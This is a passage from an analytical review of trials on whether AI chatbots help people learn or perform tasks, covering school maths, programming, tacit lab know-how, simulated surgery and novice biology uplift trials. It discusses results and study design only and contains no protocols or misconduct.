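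Differences in study time can bias an average effect in either direction. In Nigeria the chatbot group got about 13 more hours of English than the control group, and a meta-analysis would count the whole gain as an effect of AI. In the gardening experiment the chatbot users chose to stop sooner, so part of their apparent loss may come from studying less.

The choice of test also makes results harder to interpret. As with human tutors, narrow tests written by the researchers tend to show larger gains than broad exams. Some studies also score work that students did while the chatbot was still available, but *Beyond Access* points out that scores from practice with help are not direct evidence of what students can do alone. Most of the early studies were brief experiments in wealthy countries, and the novelty of a chatbot may keep students interested for an hour but not for a term.

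The trials' small size is another reason to doubt the large averages. The 12 trials in health education had about 80 students each, and trials of human tutoring also reported their largest effects at that size. Small trials that found no effect may have gone unpublished. The health meta-analysis plotted the trials' results against their precision and found no sign of missing trials, but a plot of only 12 very different trials could easily fail to reveal them.

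When a journal retracts a trial because its data are unreliable, the trial's result stays in every meta-analysis that already included it until someone recalculates the average. In a meta-analysis of only a dozen trials, one false result of 2 SD or more could noticeably raise that average.

The most useful meta-analysis for the argument about repackaged information would include only trials that compared an AI system with web search, gave both groups the same amount of time and ended with a test that learners took alone. Too few such trials exist so far to combine. Stadler and colleagues' experiment meets these criteria, but Yu and colleagues let people stop when they liked, as did Melumad and Yun in the experiments where ChatGPT users spent less time.

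## Doing a task with help and learning to do it

In most of the AI trials above, researchers took the AI away before the final test. That is the right way to measure what a student has learned, but someone who asks a model for help with a task usually still has the model while doing it. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with help, and retained skill is how well they do it later without help. Help can raise both, neither, or only one of them, as the invented cases in this table show.

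| | Retained skill rises | Retained skill does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Assisted performance rises** | A tutor gives hints until a student solves a problem, and the student solves the next one alone | A friend reads out the answers and the student copies them |
| **Assisted performance does not rise** | A coach has a swimmer keep switching between strokes, which looks worse in training but leads to better swimming a month later | A tutor explains in terms the student can't follow |

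### Why smooth practice can mislead

The swimmer's case is the least intuitive, but psychologists have known for almost a century that people and animals can learn without showing it. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed the evidence in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define learning as a relatively permanent change that lets someone use knowledge later and in new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it.

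In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day. Some rats got no food at the end for the first ten days, and in that time they made as many wrong turns as rats that never got any. When food appeared on day 11, their errors quickly fell to about the level of rats that had been fed all along. They had been learning the maze during those ten days, even though their behaviour seemed aimless.

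Repeating the same exercise usually improves performance during the session, but spreading practice out usually leads to better memory later. Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman found that British postal workers learned to type postcodes more effectively when their practice was more spread out. Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that people often learn the most under the conditions that produce the most errors in practice. Learners tend to miss this because they take smooth practice as a sign of progress. An AI model that prevents errors during practice might therefore reduce how much someone learns.

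### A school trial with two chatbots

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (later published in a journal as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*), measured both outcomes with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty mathematics classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered around 15 percent of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

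The classes differed only in the help available during practice. One group had their textbook and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot that was given the problem the student was working on. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct answers and common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score, with help | Exam score, alone | Effect on practice (SD) | Effect on exam (SD) |
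|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% | – | – |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | +0.48 | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | +1.26 | −0.01 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The 17 percent fall looks large because the scores were low to begin with. It is about a fifth of an SD, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a third of an SD. GPT Tutor, which gave careful hints, more than doubled practice scores, but its students did about as well on the exam as those who practised with a textbook. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an exam gain of more than about 0.1 SD.

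Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked the chatbot that question ten times for each problem, it was right only 51 percent of the time. If students had studied its solutions and absorbed the mistakes, faulty reasoning on a practice problem would have lowered their scores on the matching exam problem. Scores were not noticeably lower, so students seem to have copied the answers without taking much in.

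Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. GPT Tutor had both the right answers and instructions to withhold them, so the trial can't show how much of its advantage over GPT Base came from the hints and how much from accuracy.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults learning on the job. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant running on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

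The programmers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 SD. The paper gives this as 17 percent, though 4.15 points is closer to 15 percent of the total. With so few people, the true gap could be as small as 0.2 SD or as large as 1.3. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. However, all 26 people with the assistant completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

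The trade-off was sharper in a pilot with 20 people, where the group with AI finished much faster and scored far lower on the quiz. Many people without AI had got stuck on details of Python unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about these to the main study. Much of the assistant's apparent speed advantage may have come from removing obstacles that slightly better instructions could also remove.

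Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
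| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Some participants just pasted in code, while others also spent a few minutes asking questions about it afterwards, and the two groups had very different quiz scores. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

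### Newer trials

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the same effect in three experiments with 1,222 online participants and a newer model, GPT-5. Some participants solved a series of problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and others worked without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

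In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had earlier been given the assistant solved 57 percent of the final problems, and the others solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the unassisted group, while similar people in the assisted group stayed in because the assistant helped them. When the researchers fixed this in a second, larger experiment, the assisted group solved 71 percent and the unassisted group 77 percent, a smaller gap of 0.20 SD. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 and 89 percent, a gap of 0.42 SD. The assisted group also skipped more questions, although in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

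In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had an assistant. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers. Everyone took the final test within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the loss would last.

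*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several trials that distinguish getting help with a task from learning to do it. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT significantly improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. André Barcaui (2025) gave participants a surprise test after 45 days, a much longer delay than in most studies. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

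Other trials found that AI increased retained skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that access to AI during a study session raised scores on a later test without it, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. Fan gives the first gain as 0.27 SD, among 211 participants. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but excluding the rule-breakers still left a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain close to the average for human tutoring: 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised paper exams, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59.

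Fan suggests that how much people learn with AI help depends on who does the thinking. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy while the AI assessed and guided them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Learners tend to do worse when the AI produces the work and they hand it in. Fan doesn't consider this explanation established, because researchers have randomly assigned different chatbots and kinds of feedback but can't assign how hard someone thinks.

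### Which of the two is uplift

An ordinary uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task while they have help. Schools care about the skill pupils retain because pupils will eventually have to manage without the teacher, whereas someone who keeps access to a model may never have to manage without it.

An experiment at the consulting firm BCG shows that people can do a task better with help without learning to do it. BCG ran it with researchers from Boston University and OpenAI, and 480 of its consultants and 44 of its data scientists took part. The consultants, who were not programmers, tried data-science tasks that ChatGPT could not complete by itself. BCG's *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* reports that on a coding task, consultants with AI reached 86 percent of the data scientists' standard, 49 points above those without it. On a later knowledge test without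 AI, those who had used it did no better than those who had not. In Fortune (2024), the researchers compared the technology to an exoskeleton, which strengthens its wearer only while it is on.

ChatGPT did not improve these consultants' scores on the knowledge test, but it brought them most of the way to a specialist's standard on the coding task. A weak learning result therefore does not show that uplift is low. This also applies to the sunscreen and gardening experiments, where people wrote their advice from memory. However, the coding scores don't show that the consultants had become data scientists.

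This makes tutoring a weaker analogy for estimating uplift. Bloom's two sigmas and the later average of about a third of an SD both come from tests students took alone. A person who still has the model could gain much more than that, as the students with GPT Tutor did during practice, or less if the model makes mistakes a human tutor wouldn't. Tech support is a closer comparison than tutoring for someone who keeps access to the model.

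The distinction also affects what restrictions on a model can achieve. If a company closes a user's account, the user loses the model's help but keeps any skill they have gained. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the company can't take away the help either.

### When the user can't check the help

A serious objection to treating assisted performance as enough is that a person who has not learned a subject may not know what to ask, may accept a wrong answer, and may not know what to do when something fails unexpectedly. The BCG Henderson Institute raised part of this concern about its own experiment, warning that employees might not know enough to check their work.

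The best evidence on wrong answers comes from the Turkish school, where Bastani and colleagues estimated how GPT Base's reliability on a problem affected students' practice scores. Students with the chatbot scored about 36 points higher out of 100 than students with only a textbook when it was always right, and the estimates imply that they would have scored about 9 points lower if its reasoning had always been wrong. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although high-school students should find them easier to catch. Either the students couldn't spot the errors or they didn't look for them. Someone with more at stake might check more carefully, but that would help only if they knew enough to recognise a mistake.

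Even so, a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised practice scores by almost half. This was possible because each problem counted separately, so a wrong answer lost a student only the marks for that problem. The same chatbot would have been much less useful on a task where one unnoticed mistake ruins the whole result, like the bookcase whose glue has set. A current model would rarely get high-school mathematics wrong, but on a harder task where it did make mistakes, a novice would be no better at noticing them. Novices may also fail to use everything a model offers, and in some biology trials they scored lower with a model than the model did alone.

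Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in the quiz questions on debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which was probably good practice. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that people need debugging skills to tell when a model's code is wrong and why. But the quiz did not allow AI, so it doesn't measure how well these people would have fixed a fault with the assistant's help. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code took the longest of any group, so recovering from errors this way may be slow.

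The evidence on asking good questions is mixed. In the Nigerian trial, stronger students gained most from a chatbot, which fits the idea that it takes some knowledge to use one well. But a model can also suggest the next step without being asked, which might partly make up for a user not knowing what to ask. In a semester-long trial of AI feedback by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan describes, the odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with feedback on what to change as with only prompts to reflect. Novices who got only the reflective prompts often didn't know what to do with them.

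None of these trials tested the situation the objection describes, in which something unexpected goes wrong while the person still has the model. All of Shen and Tamkin's participants also had at least a year's experience with Python, so they were not beginners. A direct test would give the same model to novices and to people trained in the subject, introduce a fault partway through the task, and count how many in each group recovered.

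## Hands-on skills and knowledge that is not written down

Most of the tutoring described so far covered mathematics, science or reading, which students can learn from words and show on a test. Building or repairing something also depends on how a person moves, how hard they press and what they notice, and written instructions often leave these out. Lentzos and colleagues stressed the importance of this know-how, while Brent and McKelvey played it down.

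### What instructions leave out

Researchers call such know-how tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or did not, put into words, formulae or diagrams. A tutor who works only in text might supply what an expert left out, but only if it can be written down.

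Collins distinguished several kinds of unwritten knowledge while studying physicists who measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. The crystal hangs from a thread, and friction at the thread cuts the vibration short. A Moscow team had reported very long vibration times about 20 years earlier, and laboratories elsewhere had tried for some years to match them. Physicists at Glasgow University matched the Moscow result in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from one of the Russian experimenters.

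| Why the instructions have a gap | Example from the sapphire experiments | What a text-only tutor could do |
|---|---|---|
| The author kept it secret or had no space for it | A poorer vacuum is good enough for trial runs | Supply it, if someone has written it down elsewhere |
| The author would explain if asked, but nobody thinks to ask | The thread should be very short | Suggest the question, and perhaps answer it |
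| People have to see or feel it | How much grease to put on the thread | Give a rough description |
| The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Some details of clamping and greasing | Nothing, until someone notices it |

The Russians had published a book that mentions the importance of a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal. But no words describe exactly how much fat to use. The Glasgow group learned to judge it by watching their visitor, who sometimes greased a silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. They also learned patience. They had tended to accept a result when several runs agreed, whereas he would spend days making tiny adjustments before he believed it.

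The lesson about patience could be written in one sentence, and Collins suggests that scientific papers should report how many attempts a result took and how long each one lasted. An Australian group reported matching the Russian result independently in the same summer, so personal contact was not strictly necessary either. But all these people were trained physicists. Collins thought they already shared a broad scientific "language" that people absorb through long practice and cannot fully explain, and a novice would lack that too.

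### Laboratories copying a laser

An earlier study, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), followed a new device from one laboratory to others. In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. In 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists there and later at five laboratories in North America.

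Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article gives enough detail to prove the result but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss something important.

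Even experts who shared openly could not pass on everything, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, the metal parts that carry current into the gas, and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to follow the equations and found it impossible. But a British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

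These cases don't prove that nobody could have built the laser from text. The technique was new, the early articles gave little detail, and Collins says the field was probably unusually suitable for making his point. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. But when scientists at one American laboratory set out to follow it, they first telephoned the authors to check how precise the parts had to be.

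If these laboratories had had a current chatbot limited to what was in print in 1971, it could have taught electronics to a group that was weak in it. That might have saved some visits, because laboratories with more of the right expertise tended to need fewer. It could also have listed reasons why an exact copy might fail, or led them to question whether the electrodes had to be so precise. But it could not have provided what the Canadians held back, or the information that banister rail worked if nobody had published it.

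Scientists twice told Collins that they had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A chatbot trained on text is in much the same position. But two anecdotes are thin evidence, and those informants may have known less than they thought. Taber (2013), reviewing one of Collins's later books, says Collins came to see this kind of craft knowledge as belonging more to a community than to any one person. Some of the laser know-how was much simpler and could be written in one sentence, such as that banister rail is good enough for the electrodes. Collins estimates that cooperation between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 on the electrodes alone.

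The laser study gives sceptics a better argument than the repackaging claim. Some of the important information about a new technique isn't public, and a model trained only on public text can't supply it by explaining that text well. This gap should shrink as the technique matures, because scientists get better at describing what they do and companies start selling ready-made equipment. Two or three firms were already selling versions of the laser by 1974.

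### Help that responds to each move

A tutor who responds to mistakes can help a learner even when a demonstration already shows every step. In 1978, David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton taught three- and four-year-olds to build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. Some children got only demonstrations, some only spoken instructions, and some a mixture. With the rest, the tutor followed a rule of giving more specific help after a mistake and less after a success. Those children later did best at building the pyramid alone. The experiment was small and the learners were very young, but it is a fairly clear example of interaction helping with a manual task.

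To correct a physical skill, a tutor has to see each move the learner makes, diagnose the mistake, prescribe a change, and check whether the change worked.

An AI tutor for surgery, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), does all four with measurements. Trainees remove a virtual brain tumour using two instruments connected to a simulator, which records how they move and how hard they press. Five times a second, ICEMS compares the trainee with expert surgeons on measures such as force and the risk of bleeding. It counts an error when the trainee differs from the experts by more than one standard deviation for more than a second. It then speaks an instruction and keeps measuring to detect whether the trainee has corrected the error.

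### AI tutors in simulated surgery

The McGill University laboratory that developed ICEMS has run several trials of AI tutors on its simulator. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) tested an older system that gave feedback after each attempt. They randomly assigned 70 medical students to the AI tutor, a human instructor or no feedback. The instructors were senior trainee neurosurgeons who watched the simulator's screen remotely because of the pandemic. Students practised five times and then did a longer, more realistic operation.

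ICEMS scored every performance from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). By the last practice, students with the AI tutor averaged 0.14, those with an instructor −0.62, and those with no feedback −0.56. But the same laboratory built both the tutor and the scoring system, and the instructors did not know what the tutor measured. Experts who did not know which group each student was in also rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale. They gave the AI group 4.63, the instructor group 4.40 and the group without feedback 3.86. The AI group's lead over the others was not statistically significant. As with ordinary tutoring, the gain looked much larger on the researchers' own measure than on the independent one.

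The AI tutor gave feedback on only four measures, but it also changed skills it did not teach. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same trial using 180 measures and found 52 outside the tutor's lessons that changed among the AI-tutored students but not among those without feedback. They did not adjust for the number of tests, but chance alone would make only about nine of 180 look significant, so most of these changes are probably real.

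Some were improvements, such as less damage to healthy brain tissue. But students with the AI tutor also moved their dominant hand and removed the tumour more slowly than students who had no feedback, which left them further from the experts' standard. The tutor had told them to limit the acceleration of their other hand, and they may have slowed both.

The slowness may not have been harmful. Students without feedback got faster with practice, but they also damaged more healthy tissue, and the experts who rated the videos thought the AI-tutored students moved with less wasted motion. A beginner removing a brain tumour should probably be slow and careful. Still, the tutor did not check these measures, so it would also have missed a worse side effect.

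*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) tested ICEMS as a tutor with 87 medical students who were new to the simulator. ICEMS detected errors in all three groups, but the groups differed in who chose the correction and who spoke it.

| Who chose the words | Who spoke them | Students | Score on the realistic operation, without help |
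|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 30 | −0.35 |
| AI | Trainee neurosurgeon | 29 | −0.32 |
| Trainee neurosurgeon | Trainee neurosurgeon | 28 | −0.14 |

Students whose instructor could choose his own words scored 0.20 points higher than those taught by the AI tutor. That is about 0.7 SD, although the true difference could be as small as 0.2 SD. Students whose instructors only read out the AI's words scored about the same as the AI group on this operation, so the advantage seems to have come from fitting the correction to the student. However, one person gave all the personalised teaching, and he may have been a better teacher than the two who read from the script. Five of his 28 students had used a virtual-reality surgical simulator before, compared with one of the 30 in the AI group, though the groups began with similar scores.

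In an earlier trial that Giglio and colleagues describe, ICEMS taught better than human instructors who could not see its data. Together, the trials suggest that precise observation helps human teachers too.

Newer reviews have not settled whether AI or human instructors teach surgical skills better. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials and found no reliable difference in technical skill. Results from the two Montreal trials differed so much that their average means very little. The third trial, by Sun and colleagues (2025), was the largest, with 124 students. Expert ratings averaged 3.90 for students with the AI tutor and 4.20 for those with a human, but the difference was not reliable. Another 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*,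 found that AI tutoring raised expert ratings by 0.20 points, but with low certainty. So an automated tutor can help beginners improve a physical skill, at least on a simulator that measures what they do.

### What a chatbot can observe

A chatbot that works only in text has no such measurements and depends on the learner's description. Suppose someone building the bookcase keeps stripping the screw heads and tells a chatbot that the screws won't go in. The screwdriver might be the wrong size, the person might be pressing too lightly or holding it at an angle, or the hole might be too narrow. Unlike a manual, the chatbot can ask about each of these. But a beginner who hasn't noticed the angle will say the screwdriver is straight, and the chatbot may then rule out the real cause.

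Many chatbots now accept images, and some accept video. A photograph of the damaged screw could help with the diagnosis, since a worn slot may suggest that the screwdriver was the wrong size, but it wouldn't show how the person held the tool. Video could show the angle, if the camera was pointing at the right place and the model recognised the problem. It could also let the model check the next attempt. Neither a photograph nor a video would directly measure how hard the person was pressing.

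The remote instructors in the 2022 surgery trial taught by watching a screen. Compared with no feedback, their teaching reliably improved the distance students kept between the two instruments, which is easy to see. Fazlollahi and colleagues report no such improvement in how hard students pressed, which is difficult to see, although the instructors also didn't know the trial was measuring it. The experts who rated the videos still thought these students handled tissue and instruments better than students without feedback. A chatbot with good video might therefore help quite a lot and still miss errors of pressure or touch.

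ICEMS also corrected trainees while they were still operating, whereas someone typing to a chatbot usually has to stop work first. This delay matters a lot when a mistake takes a second and leaves nothing to photograph and show the chatbot. It matters little when building a bookcase, because a bad joint will still be there when the answer arrives.

How much a chatbot can help with physical work depends partly on whether the learner can see and describe evidence of a mistake. A child can see that two blocks don't fit together, but the Glasgow physicists saw only that their crystal had stopped vibrating too soon, which any of a dozen details could have caused.

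## Trials of AI help in biology, read as tutoring experiments

Uplift trials directly measure how much a language model helps someone with biology, which the comparison with tutoring can only suggest. In trials with written questions, novices with models did much better, but a trial in a physical laboratory showed no clear benefit.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston in summer 2025, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant work. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that represented the laboratory work of making a virus.

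The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control group with only internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but not the AI summaries that appear above search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

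Participants got a short statement of each goal but no lesson or instructions. They worked out for themselves what to do and which supplies to ask for, and could try as often as they liked. Assessors checked each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from.

Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent). The table shows the success rates for each task, from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

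| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Core: growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core: final task | 12% | 18% |
| Follow-up measurement | 7% | 10% |

Growing cells is the only task with a sizeable gap between the groups. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead that large about 6 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would roughly double that figure. The model group did reach the standard about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

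If success depends on a skill that follows a bell curve, a rise from 55 to 69 percent is a gain of about 0.36 SD, almost exactly the average for human tutoring. The match may be a coincidence, because the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 0.75 SD, and this task had the largest difference of the five.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the group with AI access ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because the same people produced all 22 results and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones.

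The trial was too small to support a firm conclusion about the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent in the control group and 40 percent in the model group. In a companion survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 percent for the control group and 27 percent for the model group. There were only nine successes across both groups, so one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better.

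If the models helped as much as an average tutoring programme (0.37 SD), the share of people completing the sequence would rise from 6.6 to about 13 percent, roughly doubling the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling. The result therefore counts against the very large benefit that many experts expected, but it is compatible with a benefit the size of ordinary tutoring or with no benefit.

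### Questions answered at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered difficult written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the web. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single longer task, either with or without models.

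Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which Zhang and colleagues report as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, they scored 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for novices with only the web. Specialists working without AI scored 22 percent, but they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so the comparison doesn't show that the novices had surpassed them.

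The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls both studies randomised trials. That is only partly true of this one, because the ten novices who answered the written questions switched between conditions by a fixed rule. Ten is also a small sample.

Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49 percent and the assisted novices 25 percent. On a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61 and 42 percent. Pupils usually know less than their tutors, but these novices could have submitted the model's answers, so they must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good advice. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad exam on which assisted novices scored 28 percent and the best model 21 percent, although a few participants had found some of its questions online.

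Zhang and colleagues also found that about four in five assisted novices asked the models for direct answers to key questions, much as the Turkish students did with their plain chatbot. When asked what had helped most, participants most often chose explanations of concepts. But the clearest relevant difference in their written responses was that people with models corrected major errors more often. They did not give more explanations of their own. Feedback on mistakes may therefore have mattered more than explanation, as VanLehn's review of step-based tutors would suggest. The evidence is rough, because an AI system labelled the responses and the estimated increase in error correction ranges from 6 to 67 percentage points.

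### Why a ratio is not an effect size

"4.16 times more accurate" and Bloom's two sigmas measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that a model does twice as much as a tutor.

The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way. Odds are the number of successes for each failure. They are 5 to 95 at 5 percent accuracy and 17 to 83 at 17 percent, which is about four times as high. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half.

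A ratio also depends heavily on where people start, as these invented pass rates show. The last column assumes that the skill behind the pass rate follows a bell curve.

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Ratio | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 64% | 1.3 | 0.36 |

Quadrupling a pass rate can take an improvement of half an SD or more than one and a half SDs, depending on how hard the test is. A tutor who raises everyone's skill by 0.36 SD doubles the pass rate on a very hard test but raises it by less than a third on an easier one. Zhang and colleagues chose very hard questions, so even a moderate improvement would produce a large ratio between pass rates.

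By the same calculation, their result of 5 and 17 percent converts to about 0.7 SD, but that figure isn't comparable with a tutoring effect size, because the percentages also reflect how much the questions differ in difficulty.

### Planning trials and earlier studies

The task in Anthropic's two-day planning trials falls between answering an exam question and doing laboratory work. Participants with Claude 4 models scored higher than the internet-only control group and made substantially fewer errors that would make a plan fail. The text of Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

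Older models had shown little benefit in similar exercises, including RAND's study, which used models from 2023. In a study that OpenAI published in early 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions using either the web alone or the web and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. These studies tested the models of the time and are weak evidence about current ones.

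At least one planning trial has used a 2026 model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, doctoral-level biologists averaged 64 percent of the available marks with the model and 37 percent with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. Because the participants were experts, the trial does not show how much the model would help a beginner.

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. The model made no visible difference because nearly everyone did well. A tutor can't raise the scores of pupils who are already succeeding, so we can learn almost nothing about uplift from the pilot. Anthropic thought it suggested that unwritten know-how was less of an obstacle than many people believed, but eight people doing fairly easy tasks is weak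 evidence for that.

### How the trials compare with tutoring experiments

VanLehn's physics experiments offer the closest comparison on the tutoring side, because they tried to hold the content equal.

| | Physics tutoring experiments | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both groups get the same content? | Nearly, except when readers had a textbook | No, people searched for it | No, except on one task |
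| Time available | A few hours | 156 hours | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Learners | Some had taken physics, others had not | New to the laboratory, but half studied a biological subject | Little or no experience of complex experiments |
| Final test | Without the tutor | With the model | With the model |
| Kind of task | Written | Physical | Written questions and coding |

The difference in content matters most for the repackaging claim. The control groups in the biology trials had to find and combine the facts themselves, unlike the readers of the fitted physics lessons. If the model group did better, the advantage could therefore come from help with finding, selecting or explaining facts, from correction, or from information in the model's answers that was not on the web. None of these trials can separate these effects.

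The longest task in Zhang and colleagues' study comes close to a content control, because everyone received the published paper describing the method they would need and had up to two hours to study it before starting. Novices with models scored 53 percent and those without scored 58 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving participants the paper changed the task from a literature search to an exercise in interpretation.

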